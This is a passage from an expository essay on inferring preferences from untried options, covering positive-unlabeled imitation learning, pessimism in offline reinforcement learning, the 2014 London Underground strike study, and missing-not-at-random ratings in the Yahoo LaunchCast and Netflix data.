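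$$(1-\eta)\, L_0(\text{failures}) = L_0(\text{attempts}) - \eta\, L_0(\text{demonstrations}).$$

The designer penalises the classifier for every attempt it accepts as a success, then subtracts the part of the penalty due to real successes.

Suppose the expert now uses both grips equally often, so that the demonstrations resemble the robot's 40 successes. The other 60 attempts are misses, and $\eta$ is 0.4. To keep the arithmetic simple, count one error for each wrong verdict. Here are three classifiers, all of which accept every demonstration:

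| Attempts the classifier accepts | Errors if every attempt counts as a failure | Errors after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −40 |
| The 40 successes | 40 | 0 |
| All 100 | 100 | 60 |

The classifier that rejects every attempt looks perfect without the correction. With the correction, the second classifier has no errors and the third has 60, one for each miss it accepted.

A count of errors can't be −40. A classifier can reach that figure only by recognising the demonstrations from something other than success, such as the lighting. Xu and Denil therefore add a safeguard from earlier work. When the corrected figure falls too far below zero, training reverses direction and pushes the classifier to accept more of the attempts.

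They tested the method on a simulated walking figure and a simulated robot arm that had to lift a banana-shaped object or stack two cubes. The classifier worked from camera images. A trained program supplied 50 demonstrations for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking. Each result is an average of five trials. Every version came close to the expert at walking. At lifting, the corrected method came close to the expert and learned faster than ordinary adversarial imitation. It was also well ahead at stacking, but fell short of the best possible performance.

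Xu and Denil also kept some of the lifting demonstrations out of training and tested the classifiers on them. As training went on, the ordinary classifier rejected more and more of these expert demonstrations, while the corrected classifier continued to accept them all.

The designer has to supply $\eta$, the assumed share of successes. On the lifting task, a low value made the classifier reject nearly everything, and a high value made it accept nearly everything. Of the values tried, 0.5 worked best. It stayed fixed throughout training, although the true share of successes rises as the robot improves.

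### Learning from recordings alone

Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, applied the correction to robots that learn only from recordings and never get to practise. They had 8,000 recorded episodes for each of four tasks with a simulated arm. Each successful episode had a 1 in 16 chance of becoming a demonstration, and everything else went into an unlabeled pile. They set $\eta$ to 0.5 throughout. These are the average scores on two of the tasks, over three runs:

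| Source of the rewards | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for demonstrations, 0 for everything else | 58 | 208 |
| Learned, without the correction | 173 | 232 |
| Learned, with the correction | 214 | 257 |
| True rewards | 312 | 300 |

Learning a reward helped much more than the correction did on the first task, and about as much on the second. The correction brought no improvement on one of the four tasks.

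Labelling unsorted recordings with zeros can work well. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried it with a simulated robot in a maze. Adding zero-labelled recordings to a small set with true rewards raised the score from 17.2 to 82.7, close to the 83.1 the robot reached when all the rewards were true. The extra recordings show how the robot's movements change its position, which is useful even if the rewards attached to them are wrong.

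The zeros are also harmless if both sets of recordings contain the same behaviours in the same proportions. They then lower every average reward by the same fraction and preserve the ranking, just as equal exposure preserves the ranking of click rates. In less favourable cases, they lower performance substantially. A simulated hopping robot with mediocre labelled data scored 28.7 without extra recordings, 9.9 with random recordings labelled zero, and 38.9 with the same recordings correctly labelled.

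### When the expert avoids part of the task

Xu and Denil's correction uses the demonstrations in place of the robot's own successes, so it relies on the demonstrations being a representative sample of good behaviour. They were representative for Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, who drew them at random from the successful episodes. But a real expert has habits, so their demonstrations may leave out other ways of succeeding.

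In the earlier example, the expert grips only from the left, and the robot makes 20 left grips, 20 right grips and 60 misses. The true $\eta$ is still 0.4. A classifier that accepts only left grips has an estimated error count of 20 − 40 = −20, so the safeguard pushes it to accept another 20 attempts. Accepting the right grips would bring the estimate to zero, but so would accepting any 20 of the misses. If the designer had guessed an $\eta$ of 0.2, the estimate for this classifier would already have been zero, with no sign that it was wrongly rejecting the right grips.

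Xu and Denil acknowledge that the method relies on the classifier's built-in tendencies to determine which attempts it accepts. These could well help with the banana, since a lifted banana looks much the same whichever side the gripper is on. They are less likely to help if the expert avoids a whole region, such as a shelf that the robot could use.

Demonstrations are a fair sample if every good behaviour is equally likely to be demonstrated. Bekker and Davis, writing about positive-unlabeled data, call this likelihood the propensity. Good behaviour in the avoided region has a propensity of zero, and reweighting the demonstrations can't make up for the missing examples. The recordings also can't show why the expert avoids the shelf.

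Wang, Du and Xu (2023), in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, relax a different assumption, that all the demonstrations are good. They treat the demonstrations as an unlabelled mix of good and bad examples. This helps when some demonstrations are bad, but not when good behaviour was never demonstrated.

The problem remains in current work. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) notes that adversarial methods rely heavily on the coverage and quality of the demonstrations, and that trying to use fewer demonstrations makes this reliance worse. The positive-unlabeled correction is also still used, for example in *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025), which trains robots to reach goals from recorded data.

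A newer approach gives the classifier a tie option. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use adversarial imitation to train language models on expert answers. Their classifier compares an expert's answer with the model's answer to the same question, and either labels one as the expert's or returns a tie. On a set of mathematics problems, their smallest model got 41.3% right, compared with 38.6% without the tie option and 36.9% without the side-by-side comparison. Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the benefit of the tie option is uncertain.

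Ties would also solve only part of the problem. The classifier earns one point for identifying the expert and, in the settings tested, between 0.52 and 0.60 of a point for a tie. It therefore scores best by declaring a tie only when its chance of identifying the expert is little better than even. An equally good answer that is recognisably different from the expert's would still lose.

### Marking down the untried on purpose

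There can be good reasons to mark down untried options deliberately. Offline reinforcement learning learns how to act from past records alone. It is meant for settings such as medicine, where experimenting on people could do serious harm, as Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. A system trained this way can't test its estimates. If it picks the action with the highest estimated value, it will tend to pick actions it has overestimated.

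Suppose doctors have given treatment A many times, and a system estimates its value at 0.6, give or take 0.05. Nobody has tried treatment B, and the system extrapolates a value of 0.8, give or take 0.5. A system that compares only the estimates chooses B. A pessimistic system first subtracts the margin of error, which gives 0.55 for A and 0.3 for B, so it chooses A.

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) set out a formal case for this. Systems that can experiment often add a bonus to uncertain options so that they will try them, and the paper's method turns the bonus into a penalty. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, writes the pessimistic value of an action as

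$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) + \hat{P}\hat{V}(s,a) - \Gamma(s,a),$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the estimated immediate reward, $\hat{P}\hat{V}$ is the estimated value of what follows, and $\Gamma$ is a penalty that grows with uncertainty. The system will avoid actions with little data behind them, even if their true value is high.

The penalty is a reason not to choose B yet. It doesn't mean that B is bad or that a patient would dislike it. If someone later tries B and it works, the margin shrinks and B's score goes up. With SQIL, by contrast, each time the robot tries the right grip, the training data gain another zero reward for it.

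A designer can keep the two ideas apart by storing the estimate and the margin separately. An entry of 0.8 with a margin of 0.5 shows that B is untested and possibly excellent, so it may be worth asking the patient about it. If the system stores only the difference, 0.3, a second program that infers the patient's preferences from it will treat caution as dislike.

Pessimism can also hide a mistake about what someone values. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated hopping robot on rewards that were zero everywhere, random, or the reverse of the true ones. The robot often performed better than the programs that had produced its data, because pessimism kept it close to the recorded behaviour and the recordings favoured staying upright. Good performance from a pessimistic robot is therefore weak evidence that it has the right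 rewards. Li and colleagues warn that recordings can also be biased against what the user wants, and then even the correct rewards wouldn't produce the right behaviour.

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) question whether the penalty is always necessary. In one example, a slot machine has two arms, and the records show that the first pays out half the time but contain nothing about the second. With a large enough penalty, the system pulls the first arm forever. Their alternative is to choose the strategy with the best average result across a range of possible payouts for the second arm. The system then tries the second arm briefly and stays with whichever arm is better. It loses a little if the second arm is worse and gains a lot if it is much better.

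On 33 benchmark datasets, the full method did about as well as the leading pessimistic methods, and it set new records on seven of the datasets. On the more realistic tasks, it did best when the recorded behaviour was poor, or was mediocre but fairly varied. It needs a setting where a few bad trials are acceptable, which is more likely with a slot machine than with an untested drug.

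## Commuters who had never tried the better route

Unlike the peanut shopper, who overlooked the cheaper packet, a commuter may know about another route to work and still never take it. It is usually hard to find out whether the other route would be better, because the commuter never tries it. In February 2014, a strike on the London Underground forced thousands of commuters to try other routes.

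Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, treated the strike as an experiment. Staff walked out on the evening of 4 February, and 171 of the network's 270 stations closed for at least part of the next two days, but all had reopened by the morning of 7 February. The researchers had records of every journey from 19 January to 15 February, including entry and exit stations. Most travellers paid with a numbered plastic card, so the researchers could follow each card from day to day. They kept 18,113 cards that had been used on the Underground between 7 and 10 a.m. on every non-strike working day and on at least one strike day.

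The strike blocked only some commuters' routes. The researchers compared how much habits changed afterwards among commuters whose routes were blocked and those whose routes weren't, so that anything affecting both groups alike would cancel out. Their clearest result concerns 6,946 people who had made the same journey every working morning before the strike. On 14 February, a week after the stations reopened, the share using a different pair of stations was 5.4 percentage points higher among those who had changed their journey during the strike than among those who hadn't. Their old routes were open again, so the researchers conclude that these extra switchers had found something they preferred.

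One commuter in the records had always travelled from Sydenham to Canary Wharf. During the strike this person started from Elverson Road instead, then alternated between the two starting stations for a while, and settled on Elverson Road.

The figure of 5.4 points may be too high because it would include someone who changed their journey that week for an unrelated reason, such as a new job, and kept the change. A second comparison avoids this by looking at whether the strike closed a commuter's usual station. It gives 2.6 points, which is probably too low because it misses people who had to reroute when a station where they changed trains closed. Larcom and colleagues think the truth is nearer the higher figure. Under either estimate, most people went back to their old journey. As far as two days of disruption could show, an observer who assumed each commuter's usual route was their best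 would have been right about most of them.

The Underground map may partly explain the rest, because distances on it are a poor guide to distances on the ground. Covent Garden and Leicester Square, for example, are only 260 metres apart, but plenty of people pay to take the train between them. Commuters affected by the strike were less likely to return to their old journey if the map was badly distorted around their usual stations, though this pattern did not appear in every version of the test.

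### Was it rational not to look?

According to Ormerod, an economist who wrote about the study, economists' standard objection to findings like this is that people may make mistakes at first, but the Underground stays the same for years, so nearly everyone should have learned the best route by now. A more careful version is that people do stop looking before they find the best route, but that this can be rational, because trying a new route takes effort and might make them late. Someone with a tolerable journey could reasonably decide that the search isn't worth it.

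Larcom and colleagues tested this using a rule from the theory of search. A rational person keeps trying new options until the cost of one more trial, $c$, equals the expected gain:

$$c = \int_z^\infty (x - z)\, dF(x).$$

Here $z$ is the value of the current route, $x$ is the value of the untried one, and $F$ describes how likely each value of $x$ is. The integral includes only values of $x$ greater than $z$, because a person who dislikes the new route can go back to the old one the next day.

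On average, affected commuters saved about 20 seconds each way compared with the others. The researchers assumed that the saving would last four years and valued it at about £380, using an earlier estimate of how much people dislike commuting. If commuters had been searching rationally, trying the best untried route for a single day would have had to cost them more than £380, which the researchers found implausible.

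The calculation depends on some debatable choices. The comparison based on closed stations gives a saving of only about 10 seconds each way, which would reduce the figure to roughly £190. That is still a lot for one morning's inconvenience. More seriously, $F$ should describe what commuters *expected* to find, but the calculation uses what they did find. Someone who wrongly believed that all the alternatives were slower would have been rational to keep their usual route. Larcom and colleagues acknowledge that commuters may have been too pessimistic. In the published version of the study, they also softened their conclusion from saying that search costs were unlikely to explain the behaviour to saying that search costs *alone* were unlikely to explain it.

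Beestermöller, Jessen-Thiesen and Sandkamp (2024) found something similar in a study of German rail strikes. They report that cancelled trains increased ticket sales for long-distance buses, and that sales stayed higher after the strikes ended. They also conclude that travellers had been experimenting too little. But the bus market had only recently opened to competition, so it is less surprising that many travellers hadn't tried the buses.

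Whether the commuters were rational matters less for inferring their preferences. A commuter who sensibly decides not to try a route knows no more about it than one who avoids it out of habit. At most, the decision shows that the commuter didn't expect enough benefit to justify trying the route.

### Beans that nobody eats

Pessimism about an untried option can last indefinitely, because people who avoid the option never get the evidence that would correct their belief. Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, demonstrated this with a computer game in which players chose whether to eat beans that varied in shape and number of speckles. Players gained 10 units of energy for eating a good bean and lost 10 for eating a bad one. They learned nothing about a bean they didn't eat.

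In the first experiment, 88 students saw 36 beans three times each and then sorted beans into good and bad. They correctly identified 77% of the bad beans they had seen in the game but only 61% of the good ones. A student who mistook a bad bean for a good one would eat it and discover the mistake, while one who mistook a good bean for a bad one would avoid it and go on thinking it was bad.

To check whether people simply remember bad experiences better, the researchers ran a second experiment with 208 students. Some of them learned after every refusal what the bean would have done to their score. The gap disappeared for these students but remained for those who got feedback only on the beans they accepted.

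The researchers also gave 75 students advice, supposedly from an earlier player, that round beans with few speckles were good or that they were bad. The advice was true for some students and false for others. By the fourth time one of these beans appeared, students who wrongly believed they were good were avoiding them as often as students who had been correctly warned. Students who wrongly believed they were bad mostly kept avoiding them through all 15 appearances, and in the final test did far worse on these beans than any other group.

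The setting was artificial, and the students had no other way to learn about a bean, whereas a commuter can ask a colleague or look up a journey time. But the game shows that someone can refuse an option 15 times because of a single piece of bad advice.

### What a settled habit reveals

Suppose an observer watches a commuter take route A every morning and wants to know whether the commuter would be better off on route B. The commuter has never tried B and can only guess about it, perhaps from the map. Say such guesses about which route is better are right 60% of the time, and the observer starts with no opinion.

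On the first morning the commuter takes A. If we assume that commuters always follow their guess, the observer now knows what the guess was and should be 60% sure that A is better. On the second morning the commuter takes A again because of the same guess, so the choice adds no evidence, and the observer should still be 60% sure after a year of such choices.

After the first morning, the commuter's choices did not depend on what route B is like, so the commuter would have made the same ten journeys even if B had been twice as fast. An observer who treated each morning as a fresh comparison of the two routes would still grow more confident every day, and after ten mornings would be 98% sure that A is better.

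The observer does learn more about the commuter's *opinion* by watching for more mornings. People sometimes take a route on a whim, so a long run of A makes it more certain that the commuter thinks A is better. But the observer would be wrong to treat this as growing certainty that A is in fact better.

Correcting for exposure, as one would with click data, doesn't solve this. Route B was on the map every morning, so its exposure was arguably complete, and the formula for missing clicks would then count it as disliked. The observer needs to know whether the commuter has ever tried B. Someone who took B during the strike and went back to A has rejected it from experience, but an observer who sees only the following week's journeys can't tell that person from someone who has never tried it.

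In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a program that allows for mistaken beliefs. It calculates how likely the observed behaviour would be for each of many hypothetical people, who differ in their tastes, beliefs and weakness for temptation. It then raises the probability of those who fit the behaviour well.

In one example, someone takes a roundabout walk through a simulated neighbourhood and ends up at a vegetarian café. A noodle shop there is closed. The detour suggests that the person wanted noodles if they thought the shop was open, but it isn't evidence of whether they like noodles if they knew it was closed. The program keeps both explanations, weighted by how plausible they are.

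For our commuter, the program would similarly keep both possibilities, that B is worse and that B is better but the commuter doesn't know it. This is the right answer, but it depends on what the observer assumes about people's beliefs before seeing any journeys, because the journeys can't show how often commuters are wrong about routes they never take.

### Learning from someone who is still learning

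Most people are somewhere between ignorance and full knowledge. They try things, see how they turn out and adjust. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can work out about such a learner. The learner sees the reward from each action they take, but the observer sees only the actions.

They consider two kinds of learner. The first is a *no-regret* learner. Regret is how much worse the learner has done than if they had taken the best single action every time:

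$$\text{Regret}(T) = \max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T} R^*(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} R^*(a_t),$$

where $R^*(a)$ is the true reward for action $a$ and $a_t$ is the action the learner took at time $t$. A no-regret learner may make mistakes, but their average regret per step shrinks towards zero. If total regret never exceeds $\sqrt{T}$, for example, the average is at most 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000.

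An observer can easily find a good action by watching such a learner and guessing that the best action is whatever the learner did last. With rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total shortfall is at most 1 more than the bound on the learner's regret, so the average shortfall also shrinks to zero.

An observer may be unable to learn the values of the other actions. A learner who takes route A from the first day and never changes has no regret if A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, and also has none if both are worth 0.5. The behaviour is identical, so no method can tell the two cases apart, however long the observer watches. The observer's best guess is halfway between them, at 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, which is wrong by the same amount every day. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the total error must therefore grow in proportion to time in the worst case. In the second case B is just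 as good as A, so an observer who concluded that the learner disliked B would be wrong.

The second kind is a *Boltzmann* learner, who chooses by the formula from the peanut example but uses their current estimates of the rewards. The estimates may be wrong at first, but under the model's assumptions their average error shrinks to zero. This learner sometimes takes actions they think are worse, and how often they do so is a clue to how much worse they think those actions are.

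The observer can exploit this by averaging. They count how often the learner has taken each action and find the rewards that would make the Boltzmann formula produce those frequencies. For two routes this gives

$$R(A) - R(B) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\frac{N(A)}{N(B)},$$

where $N$ is the number of times the learner has taken each route and $\beta$ is the rationality parameter from the peanut example. If $\beta = 1$ and the learner has taken A 80 times and B 20 times, the estimated advantage of A is $\log 4$, or about 1.4. Frequencies reveal only differences between rewards, so the researchers fix the sum of the rewards to get a unique answer.

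They prove that this works if the learner learns fast enough. When the learner's total error grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so its average error goes to zero. The guarantee is weaker when the learner takes some action very rarely, because a small frequency is hard to measure in relation to its size.

### A route with a count of zero

If the learner has never taken route B, $N(B)$ is zero. The averaging formula then divides by zero and gives A an infinite estimated advantage, which, read literally, means B is infinitely bad.

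Abdel Sadek and colleagues define the method as if it always gave an answer, but their guarantee holds only after the learner has taken every action at least once. They point out that this could take a long time when there are many possible actions. A listener choosing from millions of tracks will never play them all.

A programmer would probably avoid the infinity by adding a small number to every count. Adding half a trip to each route, with $\beta = 1$, gives these results for a commuter who has never taken B:

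| Mornings on route A | Estimated advantage of A |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.6 |

So B's estimated value keeps falling although nobody has learned anything about it. The estimate also depends on the number the programmer happened to add. Adding a hundredth of a trip instead would raise the first entry from 3.0 to 6.9.

The falling estimate would make sense if the commuter were a Boltzmann learner. Such a person takes every route sooner or later, so 1,000 mornings without B would mean that they rate it very low, and under the model, their ratings end up accurate. But a commuter with a fixed habit doesn't choose afresh each morning, and can only use hearsay to improve their estimate of a route they never take.

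The no-regret model doesn't cover this commuter either, if B is better. Suppose B would save five minutes each morning. The commuter's total regret is then 500 minutes after 100 mornings and 5,000 after 1,000, so the average stays at five minutes. Someone who stops exploring too early therefore breaks the no-regret assumption, and an observer who copies their last action will copy their mistake.

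An observer can't tell from the journeys whether a commuter found the best route on the first day or settled for a bad one, because both leave the same record. Regret depends on rewards that the observer never sees, including the reward from the route not taken. The strike results suggest that commuters who break the assumption are a minority, but they were identifiable in the travel records only because the strike interrupted their habits.

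Continued exploration isn't always enough. In *Learning to Choose with Categories*, Jehiel and Satpathy (2026) study people who choose by the Boltzmann formula but group options into categories. A diner, for example, might sort wines only into Bordeaux and Chianti. A third of restaurants offer only Bordeaux, a third only Chianti, and a third both. Wine is worth 2 at restaurants that offer only one kind. At those that offer both, the Bordeaux is worth 8 and the Chianti 7.

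If the diner starts out favouring Chianti, they drink it at two kinds of restaurant and rate it at about 4.5 on average. They drink Bordeaux almost only where it is the only wine, so they rate it at little more than 2. They keep choosing Chianti, although Bordeaux is better every time they have a choice. An observer would be wrong to conclude that this diner would enjoy the Chianti more, even though the diner has tried both wines many times.

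### Helping people to explore

An observer who can influence what people try is in a much better position. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already studied this case in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019). In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards, like a gambler facing several slot machines. In their version, the person asks for an option, but a robot decides which one they get. Only the person sees the reward.

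If the person knows what they like and only slips occasionally, the robot can smooth out the slips by providing whatever they ask for most often. But this can fail badly if the person is still learning. Suppose route A always takes 40 minutes and route B averages 35, but the commuter's one trip on B took 50 because of a signal failure. A commuter who always picks the route with the better average so far will go back to A for good. The robot then receives a long run of requests for A and provides A. Chan and colleagues prove that a person and robot like these can get stuck on the worse option permanently.

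In their solution, the robot makes the person try each option from time to time, less and less often, and otherwise provides what the person asks for most. After enough trips on B, the commuter's average for it approaches 35 minutes and they start asking for it. The robot doesn't need data on how long any journey took. As long as the person asks most often for whatever has gone best so far, the share of journeys on worse routes falls to zero in the long run.

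The people who learn best on their own aren't always the easiest for a robot to help. Some people stick with an option after a good result and switch after a bad one. They do poorly on their own because they keep abandoning good options after one unlucky result. But if every result is either good or bad, the robot can tell from each request exactly how the last trial went, so it can do as well as if it had seen the rewards itself. By contrast, the robot can learn almost nothing from someone who has settled into a habit.

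The London strike was a crude way to make commuters try other routes. Those who had to change their journey took an average of 4.5 minutes longer each way, on trains that were more crowded than usual. Larcom and colleagues suggest that journey-planning apps could encourage people to experiment instead. Commuters could then try other routes on an ordinary morning, with every station open.

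## Listeners asked to rate songs they had not picked

It took a strike to get London's commuters onto routes they had never tried. Songs are easier, because a researcher can play someone a song they haven't picked and ask what they think of it. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, did this with listeners to LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service. (The paper first came out in 2007.)

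The researchers wanted to explain why most collections of ratings are full of high ones. For example, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011) point out in *Recommender Systems* that about 90% of YouTube ratings were once at the top of the scale. People may like most of what is on offer, or they may dislike most of it but seldom watch or rate the things they expect to dislike. The recorded ratings could look the same either way.

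### Chosen songs and random songs

In August and September 2006, 35,786 American listeners joined the study through a link in the LaunchCast player. Each answered a survey and then rated ten songs drawn at random from a fixed list of 1,000. They saw each song's title and artist and could play a 30-second clip. The main analysis covers the 5,400 participants who had already rated at least ten of the 1,000 songs while using the service normally.

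Yahoo later released the data, adding 10,000 listeners who hadn't taken the survey. The release covers 15,400 people and contains 54,000 ratings of random songs and, according to *Response Aware Model-Based Collaborative Filtering* (2012), 311,704 ratings of songs the listeners had chosen to rate. The chosen ratings cover only about 2% of the possible pairs of listener and song, so a randomly drawn song was nearly always one the listener hadn't rated. Marlin and Zemel (2009), in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, therefore treat the random songs as a good stand-in for unrated ones. Researchers still test new methods on the Yahoo data, as in *Identifiable Deep Latent Variable Models for MNAR Data* (2026).

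Archimbaud, Alfons and Wilms (2024), in *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data*, describe how 2,361 of the more active listeners rated songs they chose and songs picked at random. Among the chosen songs, one star was the most common rating and five stars came next. Among the random songs, one star was also the most common, but each higher rating was rarer than the one below it, and very few songs got four or five stars. Marlin and colleagues found the same contrast among all 5,400 participants, with high ratings many times rarer for random songs. The two rating distributions differed markedly for at least half of the 1,000 songs, so a few unusual songs don't explain the contrast.

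On average, listeners liked the songs they hadn't picked less than the ones they had. In about 1,700 cases, someone had rated the same song both in the survey and in normal use, and the two ratings agreed well, which is evidence against the objection that people are harsher in surveys. But the listeners already knew those songs well enough to have rated them before, so the comparison can't show whether 30 seconds is long enough to judge an unfamiliar song, or whether the listener would have come to like it after hearing it a few times.

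The sample was also selective, because the participants were volunteers who had used the service enough to have rated ten songs from the list. The list contained only songs that already had at least 500 ratings, so the study provides little evidence about obscure music.

### Had listeners refused the songs they left unrated?

The survey asked participants how often they rated a song they heard, depending on their opinion of it:

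| Opinion of the song | Rate it very often | Rate it often | Rate it less often or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate it | 77.6% | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| Don't like it | 64.2% | 22.5% | 13.3% |
| Neutral | 36.5% | 26.8% | 36.7% |
| Like it | 72.6% | 25.3% | 2.1% |
| Love it | 93.9% | 5.5% | 0.6% |

When asked, 64.85% of listeners said that their preferences affected whether they rated a song. But they were least likely to rate songs they felt neutral about. Marlin and colleagues attribute this to how LaunchCast worked. Listeners could control which songs came up only by rating them, so they had reason to rate songs they wanted to hear more often or never again. Other services give people different reasons to rate things, so the pattern of missing ratings will differ.

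The researchers also estimated how often listeners had actually rated songs of each kind. For each number of stars $v$, they calculated

$$\Pr(\text{recorded} \mid v) = \frac{\Pr(\text{recorded and } v)}{\Pr(v)}.$$

The top of the fraction comes from the ratings people had chosen to give, and the bottom from their ratings of random songs. The result is the propensity for songs that a listener would give $v$ stars. These are the estimates, from 400 of the participants:

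| Stars the listener would give | Chance that LaunchCast had a rating | Chance that it had none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 97.3% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 93.7% |
| 5 | 22.5% | 77.5% |

A listener was 16 times as likely to have rated a five-star song as a one-star song. Yet most participants said they very often rated songs they hated, and their answers imply a much smaller difference. The most likely explanation is that people were answering only about songs they had heard, and they seldom heard songs they would hate because LaunchCast used their earlier ratings to decide what to play. Faulty memory could explain a gap this large only if people were badly wrong about their habits.

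If this is right, the listeners would have disliked most of the songs they hadn't rated, but they had probably never had the chance to turn those songs down on LaunchCast.

The gap between chosen and random songs doesn't prove that the ratings are missing not at random. The gap might come entirely from how the software picked songs, and an analyst with the same records could in principle adjust for that. Marlin makes a similar point in a 2008 doctoral thesis, and uses both the ratings and the survey answers about listeners' own decisions to argue that ratings are missing not at random.

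### How much one missing rating reveals

According to these estimates, more than three-quarters of the songs that a listener would have given five stars had no rating from that listener. A system that counted every unrated song as disliked would be wrong about all of them. (The 22.5% is a rough figure, because 400 people rated only 4,000 random songs and gave few of them five stars.)

The estimates also mean that a listener would give five stars to at most about 6% of the songs. Figures in Marlin's thesis imply that each participant had rated about 24 of the 1,000 songs, or 2.4%. If $b$ is the share of five-star songs, then $0.225b + 0.011(1-b)$ can't exceed 0.024, because every kind of song had at least a 1.1% chance of being rated.

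Suppose a listener would give five stars to 3% of the 1,000 songs, or 30 songs. The listener would already have rated about 7 of these. The other 23 make up 2.4% of the 976 unrated songs, so learning that a song is unrated lowers the chance that it is a five-star song from 3% to 2.4%. Learning that the listener has rated the song, without learning the rating, raises the chance to about 28%.

The absence of a rating is correlated with dislike, but it is weak evidence of it. A listener probably wouldn't love an unrated song, but this is nearly as true of a song drawn at random from the whole list. The assumption that people dislike what they haven't rated is usually correct for LaunchCast, mainly because most people don't like most songs.

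### Filling the gaps with two stars

A recommender can still do better by assuming that missing ratings are low than by ignoring them. Steck (2010) found in *Training and Testing of Recommender Systems on Data Missing not at Random* that missing ratings are useful for choosing a short list of recommendations. Steck and Xin (2010) developed the method in *A Generalized Probabilistic Framework and its Variants for Training Top-k Recommender Systems* and tested it on about 100 million Netflix ratings of 17,770 films by almost half a million people. The dataset contained only about 1% of the possible ratings.

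They invent a two-star rating for every pair of person and film, and give it a small weight. Leaving out a term that discourages overcomplicated models, training minimises

$$\sum_{\text{rated pairs}} (r - m)^2 \;+\; w \sum_{\text{all pairs}} (2 - m)^2,$$

where $r$ is a real rating, $m$ is the model's prediction for that person and film, and $w$ is the weight. If $w$ is 0.005, an invented rating counts one two-hundredth as much as a real one. There are about 100 pairs for every real rating, so the invented ratings together have half the weight of the real ones. With a weight of 1 they would outweigh them a hundred to one.

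The model describes each person and each film with 50 numbers, which it learns from all the ratings at once. Someone who has praised a lot of westerns can still get a high prediction for a western they haven't rated, because the real ratings of similar films easily outweigh the single low-weight two-star rating assumed for it. Without such ratings, a film's prediction moves towards two stars.

Steck and Xin tested the model on five-star ratings they hadn't used to train it. They mixed each five-star film with 1,000 films that the same person hadn't rated, and checked whether the model ranked the five-star film near the top. Recall is the share of five-star films that make the top $k$, and they measured it for values of $k$ up to 20.

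Models that gave missing ratings a small positive weight had better recall than a model that ignored them. The model that ignored them was good at predicting the stars people gave to films they rated, with a typical error of 0.92 stars, but it had lower recall than a plain list of the most-rated films.

Lowering the predicted ratings of all unrated films makes sense because a recommender has to choose among those films, and a model trained only on rated films has learned how people judge films they chose for themselves. Such a model will tend to be too optimistic about the rest, and lowering their scores corrects for this. Some films that the person would have loved will also be ranked too low to be recommended, but this hardly affects a list of ten recommendations as long as the top ten films are good.

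Steck and Xin also tried the idea on six months of British television viewing, covering 14,731 people and 25,777 shows. They treated unwatched shows as weak zeros. For the test, they held back some shows for each viewer and looked at the ones the viewer had watched at least 80% of. Their method ranked 67.1% of these in the top 1% of all shows, compared with 62.4% for the method of Hu, Koren and Volinsky and 54.7% for one based on similarity between shows. These results were preliminary, and they can't show how much the weak zeros helped, because Hu and colleagues' method uses them too.

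### Where the low guess fails

The Netflix test has its own weakness, since it uses only films that people chose to rate. A model could do well by predicting which films people will rate, which isn't quite the same as predicting which they would like. Steck responds that recall is still a fair estimate for the whole catalogue if every five-star opinion is equally likely to be recorded. Low opinions can then be missing in almost any pattern, because recall ignores them.

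That is a weaker assumption than that all ratings are missing at random, but it is still doubtful. *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results* (2020) argues that relevance isn't the only influence on what people consume or rate. Someone who would love two films equally is more likely to have rated the one all their friends have seen.

Steck and Xin therefore repeated the test on the assumption that five-star opinions of popular films are more likely to be recorded. They compensated by making each five-star rating of a less popular film count for more. In one version, a five-star rating of a film with 100 such ratings counted ten times as much as one of a film with 10,000. A small positive weight on the invented ratings gave the best recall even in an extreme version where every film counted equally. But as the assumed effect of popularity grew, the advantage shrank and the best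 weight became smaller. The list of most-rated films did badly in the extreme version, as did a method that filled every gap with a zero at full weight.

A simplified example shows why popularity matters so much. Suppose there are 100,000 viewers and the model gives each film a single score for everyone. With a weight of 0.005, the invented ratings for each film count as much as 500 real two-star ratings. Here is what happens to three films:

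| Film | Real ratings | Average of the real ratings | Score with invented ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 10,000 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Obscure | 100 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| New | 0 | – | 2.0 |

A score of 2.4 may be about right for the obscure film if most viewers have heard of it and decided it isn't for them, but if they have never come across it, the model wrongly treats a lack of exposure as a lack of appeal. The ratings alone don't show which is true. With a weight of 0.00005, the obscure film would score about 4.5 and rank above the well-known one, so the ranking depends on the weight the designer picks.

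The designer can tune the weight by choosing the value that gives the best recall on real ratings. But that won't help the new film, or one the service has never offered, because such a film has no five-star ratings to put in the test. Extra weight can't make up for the missing ratings, and the designer would see good recall whether viewers would have loved the film or hated it.

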